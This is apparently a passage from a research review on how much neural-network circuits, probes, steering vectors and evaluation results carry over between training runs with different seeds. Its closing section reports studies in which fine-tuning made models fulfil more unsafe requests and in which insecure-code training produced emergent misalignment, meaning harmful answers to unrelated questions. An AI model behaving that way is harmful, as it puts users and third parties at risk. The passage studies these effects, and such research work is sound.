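McCracken and colleagues also found that adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer makes the network use only a handful of frequencies instead of all of them. They don't know why the embedding has this effect, but the finding supports the suspicion that the shared embedding explains much of the difference between the two modular-addition experiments described earlier.

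McCracken and colleagues support the template mainly by showing that they could replace the inputs to the units with fitted waves and keep perfect test accuracy across many designs and seeds. In the first layer, simple waves in $a$ and $b$ were enough. Deeper layers of transformers also needed waves in $a+b$, so the networks still differ in how they carry out the template. The researchers accept this and compare it to writing one search procedure with different data structures. The template is a good case for weak universality, but it leaves out details that would matter to someone trying to change a particular network. Its extension to all groups is still a conjecture.

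### What the learning rule selects

The training method can also change the circuit when the random start is held fixed. For example, Sager and colleagues spread the solution over more units by equalizing the learning signal. With some other learning rules, the networks only memorized the training examples and never learned to add unseen pairs. Every rule that led to generalization produced the same Fourier algorithm.

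When a network first fitted its training examples under ordinary training, almost all the units took part equally. The solution became concentrated only as the network began to generalize, so the concentration isn't left over from the initial weights. Switching the learning rule after a circuit had formed also spread it out without hurting accuracy.

Networks with the same algorithm and nearly the same accuracy can therefore respond differently to changes. When Sager and colleagues deleted random units, networks with widely spread circuits were less impaired. Networks with concentrated circuits learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using their idle units.

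### The same step in another layer

In language models, researchers rarely know the full algorithm, so they usually track one recognizable step. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer to continue sequences such as "([{}])". To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. In most of their networks, the second-layer head did this, placing about 98% or more of its attention on that bracket. In larger versions of the task, blocking this connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points.

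Another seed reached comparable accuracy with the key attention step in the first layer. Sharma and colleagues saw something similar when they trained four networks to match a verb to its subject. Blocking the connection from verb to subject in the second layer reduced three networks to chance accuracy. The fourth also used the first layer, and failed completely only when they blocked the connection in both layers. Reordering heads within a layer is a parameter symmetry, but moving a head to another layer isn't, so these networks differ by more than a relabelling.

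In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that help a model work out which meaning of a word applies. "Lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb", so a useful head would attend from "lamb" to the word before it. They tested nine seeds of Pythia-14M, a very small language model. In every seed, the largest change in this attention came between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head with the strongest attention of this kind was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

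In the main Pythia-14M model, disabling two such heads made the model worse at separating word meanings. But the strongest head seems mostly to attend to the previous word, which happened to be the clue in the original sentences. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mainly to "of". They disabled heads only in the main model, so the results for the nine seeds show where the attention pattern appears but not how much each model depends on it.

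Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared heads without first choosing a function to look for. They trained most of their small designs 50 times each. An attention pattern is a table of how much each token attends to each earlier one, so patterns from two networks can be compared directly on the same text. For each head, they computed the average cosine similarity between its patterns and those of the best-matching head in the same layer of another run. In an eight-layer model, similarity was close to 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. When they allowed matches from any layer, most heads still matched one at a similar depth, but heads in the middle layers often matched one in a neighbouring layer.

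A similarity of 0.70 is hard to judge without a baseline, because attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated patterns have a cosine above zero. The differences between layers and training methods are more informative. Separating weight decay from Adam's rescaling of the gradients made the heads considerably more alike across seeds, so training choices also affect how much of a circuit recurs.

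### A shared layout with different heads

The organization of a whole network may recur even when individual heads don't match. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained four transformers, each with two layers of eight heads, varying both the initial weights and the order of the batches. For many tokens in context, they estimated how sensitive the prediction was to small changes in each head's weights. They then plotted the tokens on a two-dimensional map, placing tokens with similar sensitivities across the 16 heads close together.

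The four maps looked very much alike. Word endings lay along one side and repeated sequences along the other, and spaces that followed other spaces formed a separate fin. The maps also developed in similar ways during training, although the heads responsible differed between runs.

Some of this agreement is expected. Renumbering the heads reorders the 16 numbers in every list but leaves the distances between lists unchanged, so the map does not depend on which head does what. Some circuits also have few possible locations in a two-layer network. To continue a repeated sequence, models typically use one head that looks at the previous token and another in a later layer that uses the result, so with two layers the first head must be in layer one and the other in layer two. The mapping method can also distort large distances. But it does not force the same kinds of token into the same regions,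 so the shared layout is evidence of shared structure.

### Where the job itself differs

Searching for a particular attention pattern can show that it has moved to another layer, but it can't reveal an unexpected way of solving the task. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore counted the parts needed to carry the answer, whatever those parts do. They ran a network on one input, replaced the activations of a few parts with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed to match the second input. The circuit size is the smallest number of parts for which the output changes this way at more than a chosen rate.

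Researchers trained 30 small networks to report whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate, but at a threshold of 90%, ten needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. The researchers also tested five copies of GPT-2 small, which differed only in their seed, on sentences where the model has to name the correct person out of two. At a threshold of 95%, some copies needed two attention heads and others needed three.

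Some of these differences are superficial. One language model's circuit grew from two heads to three and shrank back during the second half of training, while the model's accuracy hardly changed. When a circuit is near the threshold, a small shift in how much each head contributes can change its size. The search for circuits also adds variation, as with sparse autoencoders. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that a discovery method can return circuits with different parts that do the same thing, so different circuits in two seeds don't necessarily mean different mechanisms.

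Across seeds, the bracket transformers do the same job in different places, and the word-meaning heads plausibly do too. This description fits the permutation networks less well. A network that uses only the sign and standard representations has no counterpart for the larger ones that another seed learned, so the two networks differ in their features, even though both belong to one family of solutions. The clearest changes of algorithm, between clock and pizza or between memorizing and generalizing, come mainly from experiments that changed the design or the training method. *What, Where, and How* (2026) makes a similar distinction after comparing two models of computer code. Both had circuits for the same concepts, but at different depths and built up differently over the layers. With only two models, however, the study couldn't separate the effects of seed, data and design.

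## Moving probes, steering vectors and feature dictionaries between networks

Even if two networks use the same feature in the same layer, each represents it in its own coordinates. If the two directions for that feature are effectively random relative to each other, the cosine between them in a 512-dimensional residual stream will typically be about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.04, in magnitude. A steering vector copied from the first network then pushes the second almost entirely in unrelated directions, and a copied probe measures almost entirely unrelated activity. If the networks differ in width, the copied vector has the wrong number of entries.

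### Fitting a map between two networks

To translate a vector from network A to network B, researchers usually start as they would when computing a similarity index, by collecting the centred activations $X$ and $Y$ of the two networks on the same texts. They then find a matrix that maps $X$ as closely as possible to $Y$ and apply it to the vector. The texts need no labels and can be about anything. The main choice is how flexible the map should be. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares three options: a rotation, which preserves all angles and distances; an unrestricted linear map; and a linear map with a penalty on large entries (ridge regression), which reduces overfitting when examples are scarce.

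The best rotation or reflection is the one behind the Procrustes distance,

$$Q=\arg\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert Y-XQ\rVert_F^2=UV^\top,\qquad\text{where}\quad X^\top Y=U\Sigma V^\top$$

is the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the cross-product of the two matrices. To see why, expand the square. The only part that depends on $Q$ is $-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top X^\top Y)$, which equals $-2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma\,V^\top Q^\top U)$. The matrix $V^\top Q^\top U$ is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1. The trace is largest when they all equal 1, and that happens when $Q=UV^\top$.

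Here is an example with two dimensions and four texts.

| Text | Activations in A | Activations in B |
|---|---|---|
| French | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| English | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Formal | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Casual | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

The cross-product and its decomposition are

$$X^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&8\\-2&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

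so $Q$ is the last matrix, a quarter turn. A's steering vector for French, (1, 0), becomes (0, 1) in B, as it should. Copied unchanged, it would have pushed B towards casual text.

If the map between two networks' activations isn't a rotation, probes and steering vectors need different translations. Suppose network B's activations are $h_B=Mh_A$, where $M$ keeps the first coordinate unchanged and triples the second. A steering vector is a displacement between activations, so it transforms as they do, and the steering vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 3). A probe must undo the tripling to give the same score as before, so the probe (1, 1) becomes (1, ⅓). The cosine between the two results is 0.6. In general, a steering vector is multiplied by $M$ and a probe by the transpose of $M$'s inverse. These two matrices are the same when $M$ is a rotation.

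A probe or classifier also has a threshold, which depends on each network's average activations. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) gives the correction. For a probe with direction $w$ and constant $b$ in A, whose translated direction in B is $\tilde w$, the new constant is

$$\tilde b=b+w^\top\mu_A-\tilde w^\top\mu_B,$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two averages. Steering vectors don't need this, because a displacement has no fixed starting point.

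### Rotations between training runs

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* reports that Csiszárik and colleagues aligned the later layers of differently initialized convolutional networks as accurately with Procrustes, which fits a rotation, as with a general linear map. This result is informative because a rotation has far less freedom than a general linear map.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) makes the stronger claim that independently trained copies of a transformer compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a uniformly random rotation. McCann used two-layer toy transformers with about 104,000 weights, which check bracket sequences, and nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream.

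McCann trained an SAE on each network and applied one seed's SAE to another seed's activations, with and without a fitted rotation. He measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the average activation, and negative for anything worse. The table gives the range of average scores across different places in Pythia-70m.

| Measure | Copied unchanged | After rotation |
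|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of a feature's activity in the two networks | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

The good reconstruction in the first row is only weak evidence that the features match. In the toy networks, the SAEs could also reconstruct random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 for the rotated activations. So reconstruction mostly tests whether the strong directions line up. The other two rows test individual features, and there the rotation recovers a substantial part of the agreement but also misses a lot of it.

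McCann also tested whether the toy networks were otherwise the same. After aligning their weights as well as he could, he used the effect of deleting each of ten components in one network to predict the effects in another. The correlations between predicted and actual effects were between 0.52 and 0.69. If the networks were exact relabellings of each other, the predictions would have been nearly perfect.

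### How random are the rotations?

The evidence for randomness comes from two statistics. One is the distance between the rotation $R$ and the identity matrix,

$$\lVert R-I\rVert_F^2=2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R).$$

The trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so the distance should be about $\sqrt{2d}$, which is 32.00 for $d=512$. The average in Pythia was 31.99. A standard test also couldn't distinguish the distribution of the rotation's eigenvalues around the unit circle from that of random rotations.

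These conditions are necessary but quite easy to meet. A matrix that shifts every coordinate one place along has a trace of zero and evenly spread eigenvalues, so it would meet both. McCann rules out that alternative separately, by showing that no reordering of the coordinates comes close to the fitted rotations. But each network could still have a few special axes, like the extreme coordinates that Elhage and colleagues found in models trained with Adam. If those axes were at different positions in different seeds, they would hardly change any of these numbers. Fitting a rotation between two unrelated sets of random vectors would also give a random-looking matrix. The results fit the view that chance picks the directions, but they can't show that two seeds differ only by a rotation.

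### Matching directions in a dictionary that doesn't work

McCann reports that SAEs trained on networks from different seeds had closely matching decoder features but failed completely when applied to each other's networks. In most places in the network, at least 98% of the features in one seed's SAE had a counterpart in another seed's SAE with a decoder cosine above 0.5, and in Pythia the average best cosine was above 0.9. He concludes that the decoders align while the encoders read from rotated coordinates.

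This is hard to accept as an account of the networks. If the activations rotate at random, decoder directions that follow the network's features must rotate with them. With 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best cosine would be about 0.16, far below 0.9. Paulo and Belrose also found a much weaker match between two SAEs trained on a single network, though they used a stricter criterion.

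A likely explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights, though McCann doesn't report whether they did. A dictionary with eight times as many directions as dimensions can rebuild activations in almost any orientation, so the decoders may have stayed near their common starting point while the encoders adapted to each network. Both observations would then be true, and the 98% would mostly reflect how the SAEs were initialized. Retraining the SAEs from different seeds would settle the question. If this explanation is right, the match should largely disappear until the rotation is applied.

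### Do rotated steering vectors work?

The steering experiments in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* don't test the abstract's claim that a Procrustes fit transfers steering vectors between independently trained models. McCann computed vectors in one network and applied them, unchanged, to the others. His post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists an improvement from rotating the vectors as a prediction.

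The measurements he did make still support half of the argument. Four of the toy networks trained with frozen copies of the first network's input and output weights. A vector that shifted the first network's estimate of bracket depth worked equally well in these four, because the shared output weights fix the direction for depth. Another vector needed about four times the strength. Shared weights can therefore keep some directions the same even when the rest of the network trains separately.

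The Pythia seeds shared no such weights. McCann tried vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and calls the result "inverted" transfer, describing it in places as a reversed sign. But he used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities change and is never negative, so it can't show a reversal. The ratios of 1.8 to 10.0 mean that the copied vectors disturbed the other networks more than they disturbed the original. A random rotation would also make a vector nearly perpendicular to the right direction rather than reverse it.

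Better evidence for rotated steering comes from Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word $t$, they computed the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word,

$$v_t=J^\top u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the word's output weights and $J$ is the average derivative of the final layer's activations with respect to the chosen layer's. They fitted a rotation between two models' vectors for 6,000 words and used it to translate the vectors for 300 others. Then they steered the second model with each translated vector and with its own vector for the same word, and compared how the probabilities of about 2,500 other words changed.

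Over 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families, the rotation gave a rank correlation between the two patterns of change of 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. This was about 92% of what an unrestricted linear map achieved (0.85 and 0.78). With shuffled words, the correlation was no better than zero. These models differ in design and data as well as in their random choices, so translation between seeds of one model might work better. The correlation doesn't measure the strength of the effect, however. When Murphy and Brostow translated vectors from language models into image classifiers that had never been trained on text, the effect was clearly in the right direction but only 23% as large as that of the classifiers' own vectors.

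Murphy and Brostow also give a reason why a rotation might be the right kind of map. Without normalization, a network could stretch its residual stream in any direction and have the next layers undo it, so the angles between vectors would be arbitrary. With normalization, which divides the stream by its length, the only changes that later layers can undo for every input are rotations and uniform rescaling. These preserve angles, so the angles are meaningful within each model. This doesn't explain why two models should have the same angles, which they leave as a conjecture.

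Steering vectors computed directly in the receiving model still work better than those translated from another model. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), Procrustes was the best translation method in every layer tested, but its vectors scored an average of 5.6 points lower than the model's own on how faithfully the text expressed the intended concept.

The other open question is whether the rotation account holds for larger models. McCann's largest networks have about 70 million weights, and he says nobody has tested the account on separate training runs of models with 10 billion or more. Murphy and Brostow's models reach that size, but they didn't come from repeated runs.

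### Transfer between model sizes

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved several kinds of tool between smaller and larger models of the same family. The pairs were Pythia-70m and 160m, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights. For each pair, they trained two affine maps together, one from the smaller model to the larger and one back, so that each roughly undid the other.

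An SAE then moves by the two rules above. Its encoder reads activations like a set of probes, so it takes the downward map $P_\downarrow$. Its decoder writes directions like a set of steering vectors, so it takes the upward map $P_\uparrow$:

$$W_e'=P_\downarrow W_e,\qquad W_d'=W_dP_\uparrow .$$

The translated SAEs were much better than random but well short of usable. Those translated from the small Gemma model to the large one left 21% to 42% of the variance unexplained. Some of this is unavoidable because a dictionary from a narrower model can only cover as many dimensions as that model has. The translated SAEs were more useful as a starting point for further training. On Pythia-160m, they reached a high explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than SAEs trained from scratch.

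Across eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70m was on average about as accurate on translated activations from Pythia-160m as a probe trained directly on Pythia-160m.

Steering vectors transferred less reliably. Chen and colleagues computed vectors that make Gemma answer in a particular European language and moved them between the two model sizes. The transferred vectors worked on average, but some did about as well as the model's own vector for that language, while others did almost nothing. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

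Individual features showed a similar split. Features that respond to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features that respond to particular meanings mostly transferred either very well or badly. A feature can also gain a new role when transferred. One GPT-2 feature that switches off an attention head still did so in the larger model, but it also activated another head there.

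All these pairs differ in size, so we can't infer from their failures how much a change of seed alone would impair transfer. The smaller model may lack some features of the larger one.

Another approach is to train one dictionary for several models jointly. *SharedSAE* (2026) gives each language model its own encoder and decoder but a common list of features. It cuts the models' tokens into windows that cover the same text, adds up the models' coefficients, and uses the sum to select which features are active for all of them. Each feature then has a direction in every model, with no separate matching step. However, the method partly builds in the agreement it finds, since the models have to use the same active features on the same text. Half of the time during training, the selection is based on one randomly chosen model, which at least trains each encoder to work without the others.

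### Reading a property and changing it

The weaker results for steering raise the question of whether probes and steering vectors should be the same directions in the first place. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

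where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations with and without a property, and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within each class. A large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference of averages, the usual steering vector. A small $\lambda$ gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot.

Suppose the mean activations for true and false statements differ by (1, 1), but the second coordinate has nine times the variance within each class. The best probe is then proportional to (1, 1/9), which gives the noisier coordinate little weight. Steering along this probe would barely change the second coordinate, even if later layers rely on both.

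In the three models, probing worked best at a small $\lambda$ and steering at a larger one, for both truthfulness and sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker compared the steering directions at equal strength, measured by how much they disturbed predictions on neutral text. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the plain difference, but for sentiment the two steered about equally well.

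They then translated the probes and steering vectors between the models, each by its own rule, using maps fitted on neutral text. Six ordered pairs of models and two properties gave 12 comparisons. Translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. Translated steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, and did worse than the translated probes in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

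This is a tendency more than an established rule. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, and all 12 come from the same three models. The original probes were also close to perfect, which compresses differences in their scores. On a scale that corrects for this, translated probes kept 65% to 79% of the original score, still more than steering in nine cases. Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment considerably worse than the neutral text.

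### Models with a common ancestor

Transfer between models fine-tuned from the same base often requires no map. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors that improve a model's mathematical reasoning, then added them unchanged to related models. The table gives the improvement as a share of the receiving model's gain from its own vectors.

| Receiving model | Vectors from base | From instruction-tuned | From maths |
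|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 1 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruction-tuned | 0.94 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B maths | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 1 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruction-tuned | 0.55 | 1 | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B maths | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 1 | 0.28 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruction-tuned | 0.74 | 1 | – |

Thirteen of the 14 transfers helped, which would be very unlikely if the coordinates had rotated at random. But the median transfer kept only about a third of the gain, and one made the model worse. Some of the effect may also come from a simple preference for an opening word. A vector trained for the last layer of the 7-billion-weight maths model mainly made it begin its answers with "To", and adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of that vector's gain. Such a preference depends on the output weights, so it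 should survive if fine-tuning leaves those weights mostly unchanged.

Common ancestry doesn't guarantee transfer if enough training separates two models. McCann compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70m run. An SAE trained on the later checkpoint had an explained variance of −0.86 on the earlier checkpoint's activations. A fitted rotation raised this to 0.73, against 0.91 on the later checkpoint itself. The size of that rotation implies a cosine of about 0.72 between a typical direction and its rotated version, compared with zero for separate seeds. So a dictionary can fail badly even when the coordinates have rotated only partly. He tested one layer of one run, so it's unclear how quickly transfer degrades during training.

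### After a new pretraining run

A lab that pretrains a model again, even with the same code and data, should assume that its old probes, steering vectors and dictionaries no longer apply. The old maps between networks no longer apply either, because each one fits a particular pair of networks at a particular pair of layers. Refitting the maps is easy because it takes only unlabelled text. Once moved, a probe needs a new threshold and a steering vector needs a new strength, because the same step can be large in one network and negligible in another.

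Checking a map on examples of the property itself takes more work than fitting it. A map can fit ordinary text well and still lose the direction for that property, as the uneven results for languages suggest. The names of SAE features also need checking, because at nearly every place in Pythia-70m, at least half of the features had a correlation below 0.5 between their activity after rotation and their activity in the original network. If there are enough labelled examples for a thorough check, it may be simpler to compute the probe or vector afresh in the new model.

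Even if a translated probe passes its check, the steering vector may still fail. A probe only needs a direction that varies with the property, whether or not the new network's later layers use that direction. Steering works only if those layers respond to the direction in the intended way, so a steering vector has to be tested by its effect on the new model's behavior, including on unrelated text.

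## What evaluations of one training run say about another

A lab that repeats a pretraining run has to test its probes and steering vectors again. It would also like to know whether the old model's other test results, such as its accuracy or how often it refused harmful requests, still hold for the new model. Reaching the same loss isn't enough to show that they do, because the loss averages over a huge number of predictions, and two models with the same average can still behave differently on the inputs that a particular test uses.

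### Similar accuracy, different answers

For the PolyPythias release, van der Wal and colleagues compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Training was largely stable, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar across the seeds of each size. Only two of the 50 runs stood out by more than two standard deviations. Both had 410 million weights and a sudden spike in loss during training. Simple statistics of the weights revealed problems in these runs long before their accuracy fell. However, the statistics predicted final accuracy reliably only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late for a useful forecast.

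Individual answers agreed much less than the averages. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa was about 0.5 for most of training. If four possible answers are equally common, $p_e$ is 0.25, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two seeds give the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

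Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five seeds of each size through training. They compared the models' probabilities for the next token, $p$ and $q$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

averaged over about 4,700 places in ordinary text. The difference between seeds went through four phases.

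| Training steps | What the models predict | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Every token about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Overall token frequencies, whatever the context | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Predictions that start to use the context | Rises sharply |
| After 2,000 | Increasingly accurate predictions | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models |

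Every model's loss kept falling during the third phase, so the models were improving while becoming less alike. This is possible because two models that predict only from token frequencies make nearly identical predictions, even though both predict badly. Once they begin to use context, each can improve on different passages first.

Runs of the smallest models never reconverged, and ended about as far apart as they were before training. Runs with different seeds agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the", but ended further apart on rare tokens than they had started. The 410-million-weight results include one of the two outlier runs, so they may understate how closely normal runs of that size agree.

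### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Differences in test scores between runs can also come from the test itself. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times. The best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. Jordan then split the test images into two halves and picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, these runs beat the average by only 0.02 points, so nearly all of the difference in accuracy was luck with a limited set of images.

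The runs still made different mistakes. Of the runs, 36.2% classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of runs should get both right, and 21.83% did. The training recipe seems to determine how hard each image is, but which of the hard images a given run gets right seems to be random.

Jordan's result applies to stable training and test data of the same kind as the training data. On other kinds of data, the runs differed in real accuracy. Ding and colleagues' comparison of similarity indices included fine-tuned BERT copies that showed the same pattern when judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found that 100 such copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test data, but between 0% and 66.2% on pairs with the subject and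 object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

Those copies shared a single pretraining run. *The MultiBERTs* provides 25 BERT models, each pretrained with a different seed, so researchers can test whether a finding applies to the training procedure or only to one set of trained weights. It also provides a statistical method that resamples both the seeds and the test examples, so the margin of error covers both.

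Averages over seeds can also hide a split between runs that succeed and runs that fail. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many model sizes, the seeds fell into two such groups. A researcher with one run per size could therefore see an ability appear suddenly as models grow, only because the larger model's run happened to fall into the successful group.

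### The representation lottery

Models with similar losses can still differ a lot in ways the loss doesn't measure. Yang and Park trained 278 small transformers on text about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, and the models' final losses were within 5% of each other. The cities had arbitrary code names, and the text never gave their coordinates, so a model had to work out the map from the relations.

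Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task. Each model was given four cities and had to state, to within 10 degrees, the angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixed cities from both groups, so a model could do well only if it had placed both groups on the same map.

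Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common answer scores 0.10, and models whose pretraining never related the two groups reached at most 0.20. Yang and Park therefore counted a run as a failure if it scored 0.205 or less. 216 runs failed, and only 15 scored 0.30 or more. Most of the failures would not have been detected without the mixed questions, because the median run answered 89% of new questions within the groups correctly.

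The pretraining loss was little help in choosing a model. Models with lower loss tended to generalize better, but the correlation of −0.41 accounts for only 17% of the variance. The 27 models with the lowest loss, a tenth of the total, included two of the 15 good ones, while a random 27 would include 1.5 on average. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 runs from the point where each first reached the same loss, and the accuracy of these models still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

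In a random sample of 43 pretrained models, each fine-tuned with ten seeds, the pretraining run accounted for 74% of the variance in the results, so it mattered more than the randomness in fine-tuning.

### Good weights or good data order?

Yang and Park tested whether a good run owes its success to its initial weights or its data order by training all 100 combinations of the initializations and data orders from ten runs. A run's original score did little to predict how well its initialization or data order would do in other combinations. The correlation between that score and the average score of the run's initialization with the other nine data orders was −0.12. The corresponding correlation for data orders was 0.02. The best run's initialization averaged only 0.15 with the other data orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with the other initializations. Two of the new combinations scored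 about 0.35, each higher than both of the runs it came from.

Success therefore seems to depend on the particular combination. But a correlation estimated from ten runs has a very wide margin of error, so either factor could still have a moderate effect on its own. Yang and Park also trained each combination only once, so some of what looks like a special match between weights and data order could be numerical noise.

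### Copying a representation

Yang and Park next tried to repair bad runs by making them imitate a good one, the teacher. In one version, the bad model trained on ordinary pretraining text while an extra loss pulled its fifth-layer activations towards the teacher's,

$$\mathcal L=\lVert h_5(x;\theta)-h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}})\rVert^2,$$

and this pull continued during fine-tuning. In the other version, the bad model learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. The table gives accuracy on the mixed questions for two bad models.

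| What the bad model copied | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The teacher's behaviour | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| The teacher's representation | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Copying behaviour moved the models' predictions closer to the teacher's. But the predictions were already similar, and many internal maps can produce nearly the same answers to the pretraining questions, so matching those answers more closely did little to correct a bad map. The new task depends on the map itself, so a model that copied only the answers was no better prepared for it.

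A separate experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers fed the true coordinates of each city into the model throughout training, accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. With the coordinates shuffled among the cities, accuracy stayed at 0.17.

The transfer was incomplete, though, because the recipients still scored below the teacher, which came from the three best runs, all with scores of at least 0.40. When one recipient was trained to copy the teacher's representation and then given ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy reached 0.20 and fell back to 0.13. Across 274 teachers, the recipient's accuracy rose with the teacher's (a correlation of 0.70), but only when the teacher's accuracy came from fine-tuning that penalized changes to its representation. In a smaller test with 29 teachers, their accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning didn't predict the benefit to the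 recipient. A run's result in the lottery therefore reflects both the representation it starts with and how much fine-tuning disturbs that representation.

### From invented cities to Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with the ten public runs of Pythia-160M and the ten of Pythia-410M. The fine-tuning text gave the city where each of 400 invented people lives and the country each city is in. For 240 of the people, it also included the question of which country they live in, with the answer. Yang and Park tested each model on that question for the other 160, which required combining two facts it had learned separately.

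After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones, where chance was 0.05. The worst small model rose from 0.22 to 0.40 when it copied the tenth layer of a better 12-layer model. Holding that layer close to its own original activations gave only 0.26, so the benefit came mainly from the other model. Copying the second layer added nothing. In the larger models, copying late layers raised one recipient from 0.28 and another from 0.37, both to about 0.5.

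This shows that a useful representation can also transfer between language models. It is weaker evidence that language models with similar losses can differ greatly, because the ten larger models include the two with loss spikes, and some of the range from 0.30 to 0.54 may come from that visibly unstable training.

Because the invented world's true map is known, researchers can test whether the representation causes the difference. Results from that world don't show how often an ordinary language task depends so heavily on one internal map, or how widely large models would vary on such a task. Yang and Park also didn't find a measurement of the pretrained model that reliably identifies the good runs. Their best measurement, how well a linear probe could read off the answer to the new task before fine-tuning, missed about half of them.

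### Safety-relevant behaviour

Developers often fine-tune released models, and even harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two models, one with 1 billion weights and one with 7 billion, on two harmless instruction datasets, using five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. The share rose in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the pairing where seeds differed most, the share was 73% for one seed and 82% for another. On a test of this length, five equally harmful models would typically spread over 4 or 5 points by chance, so the seed's real effect is probably smaller than 9 points.

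Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in 12 open models, using two fine-tuning seeds for each model. Two models showed the effect with both seeds, and three with only one.

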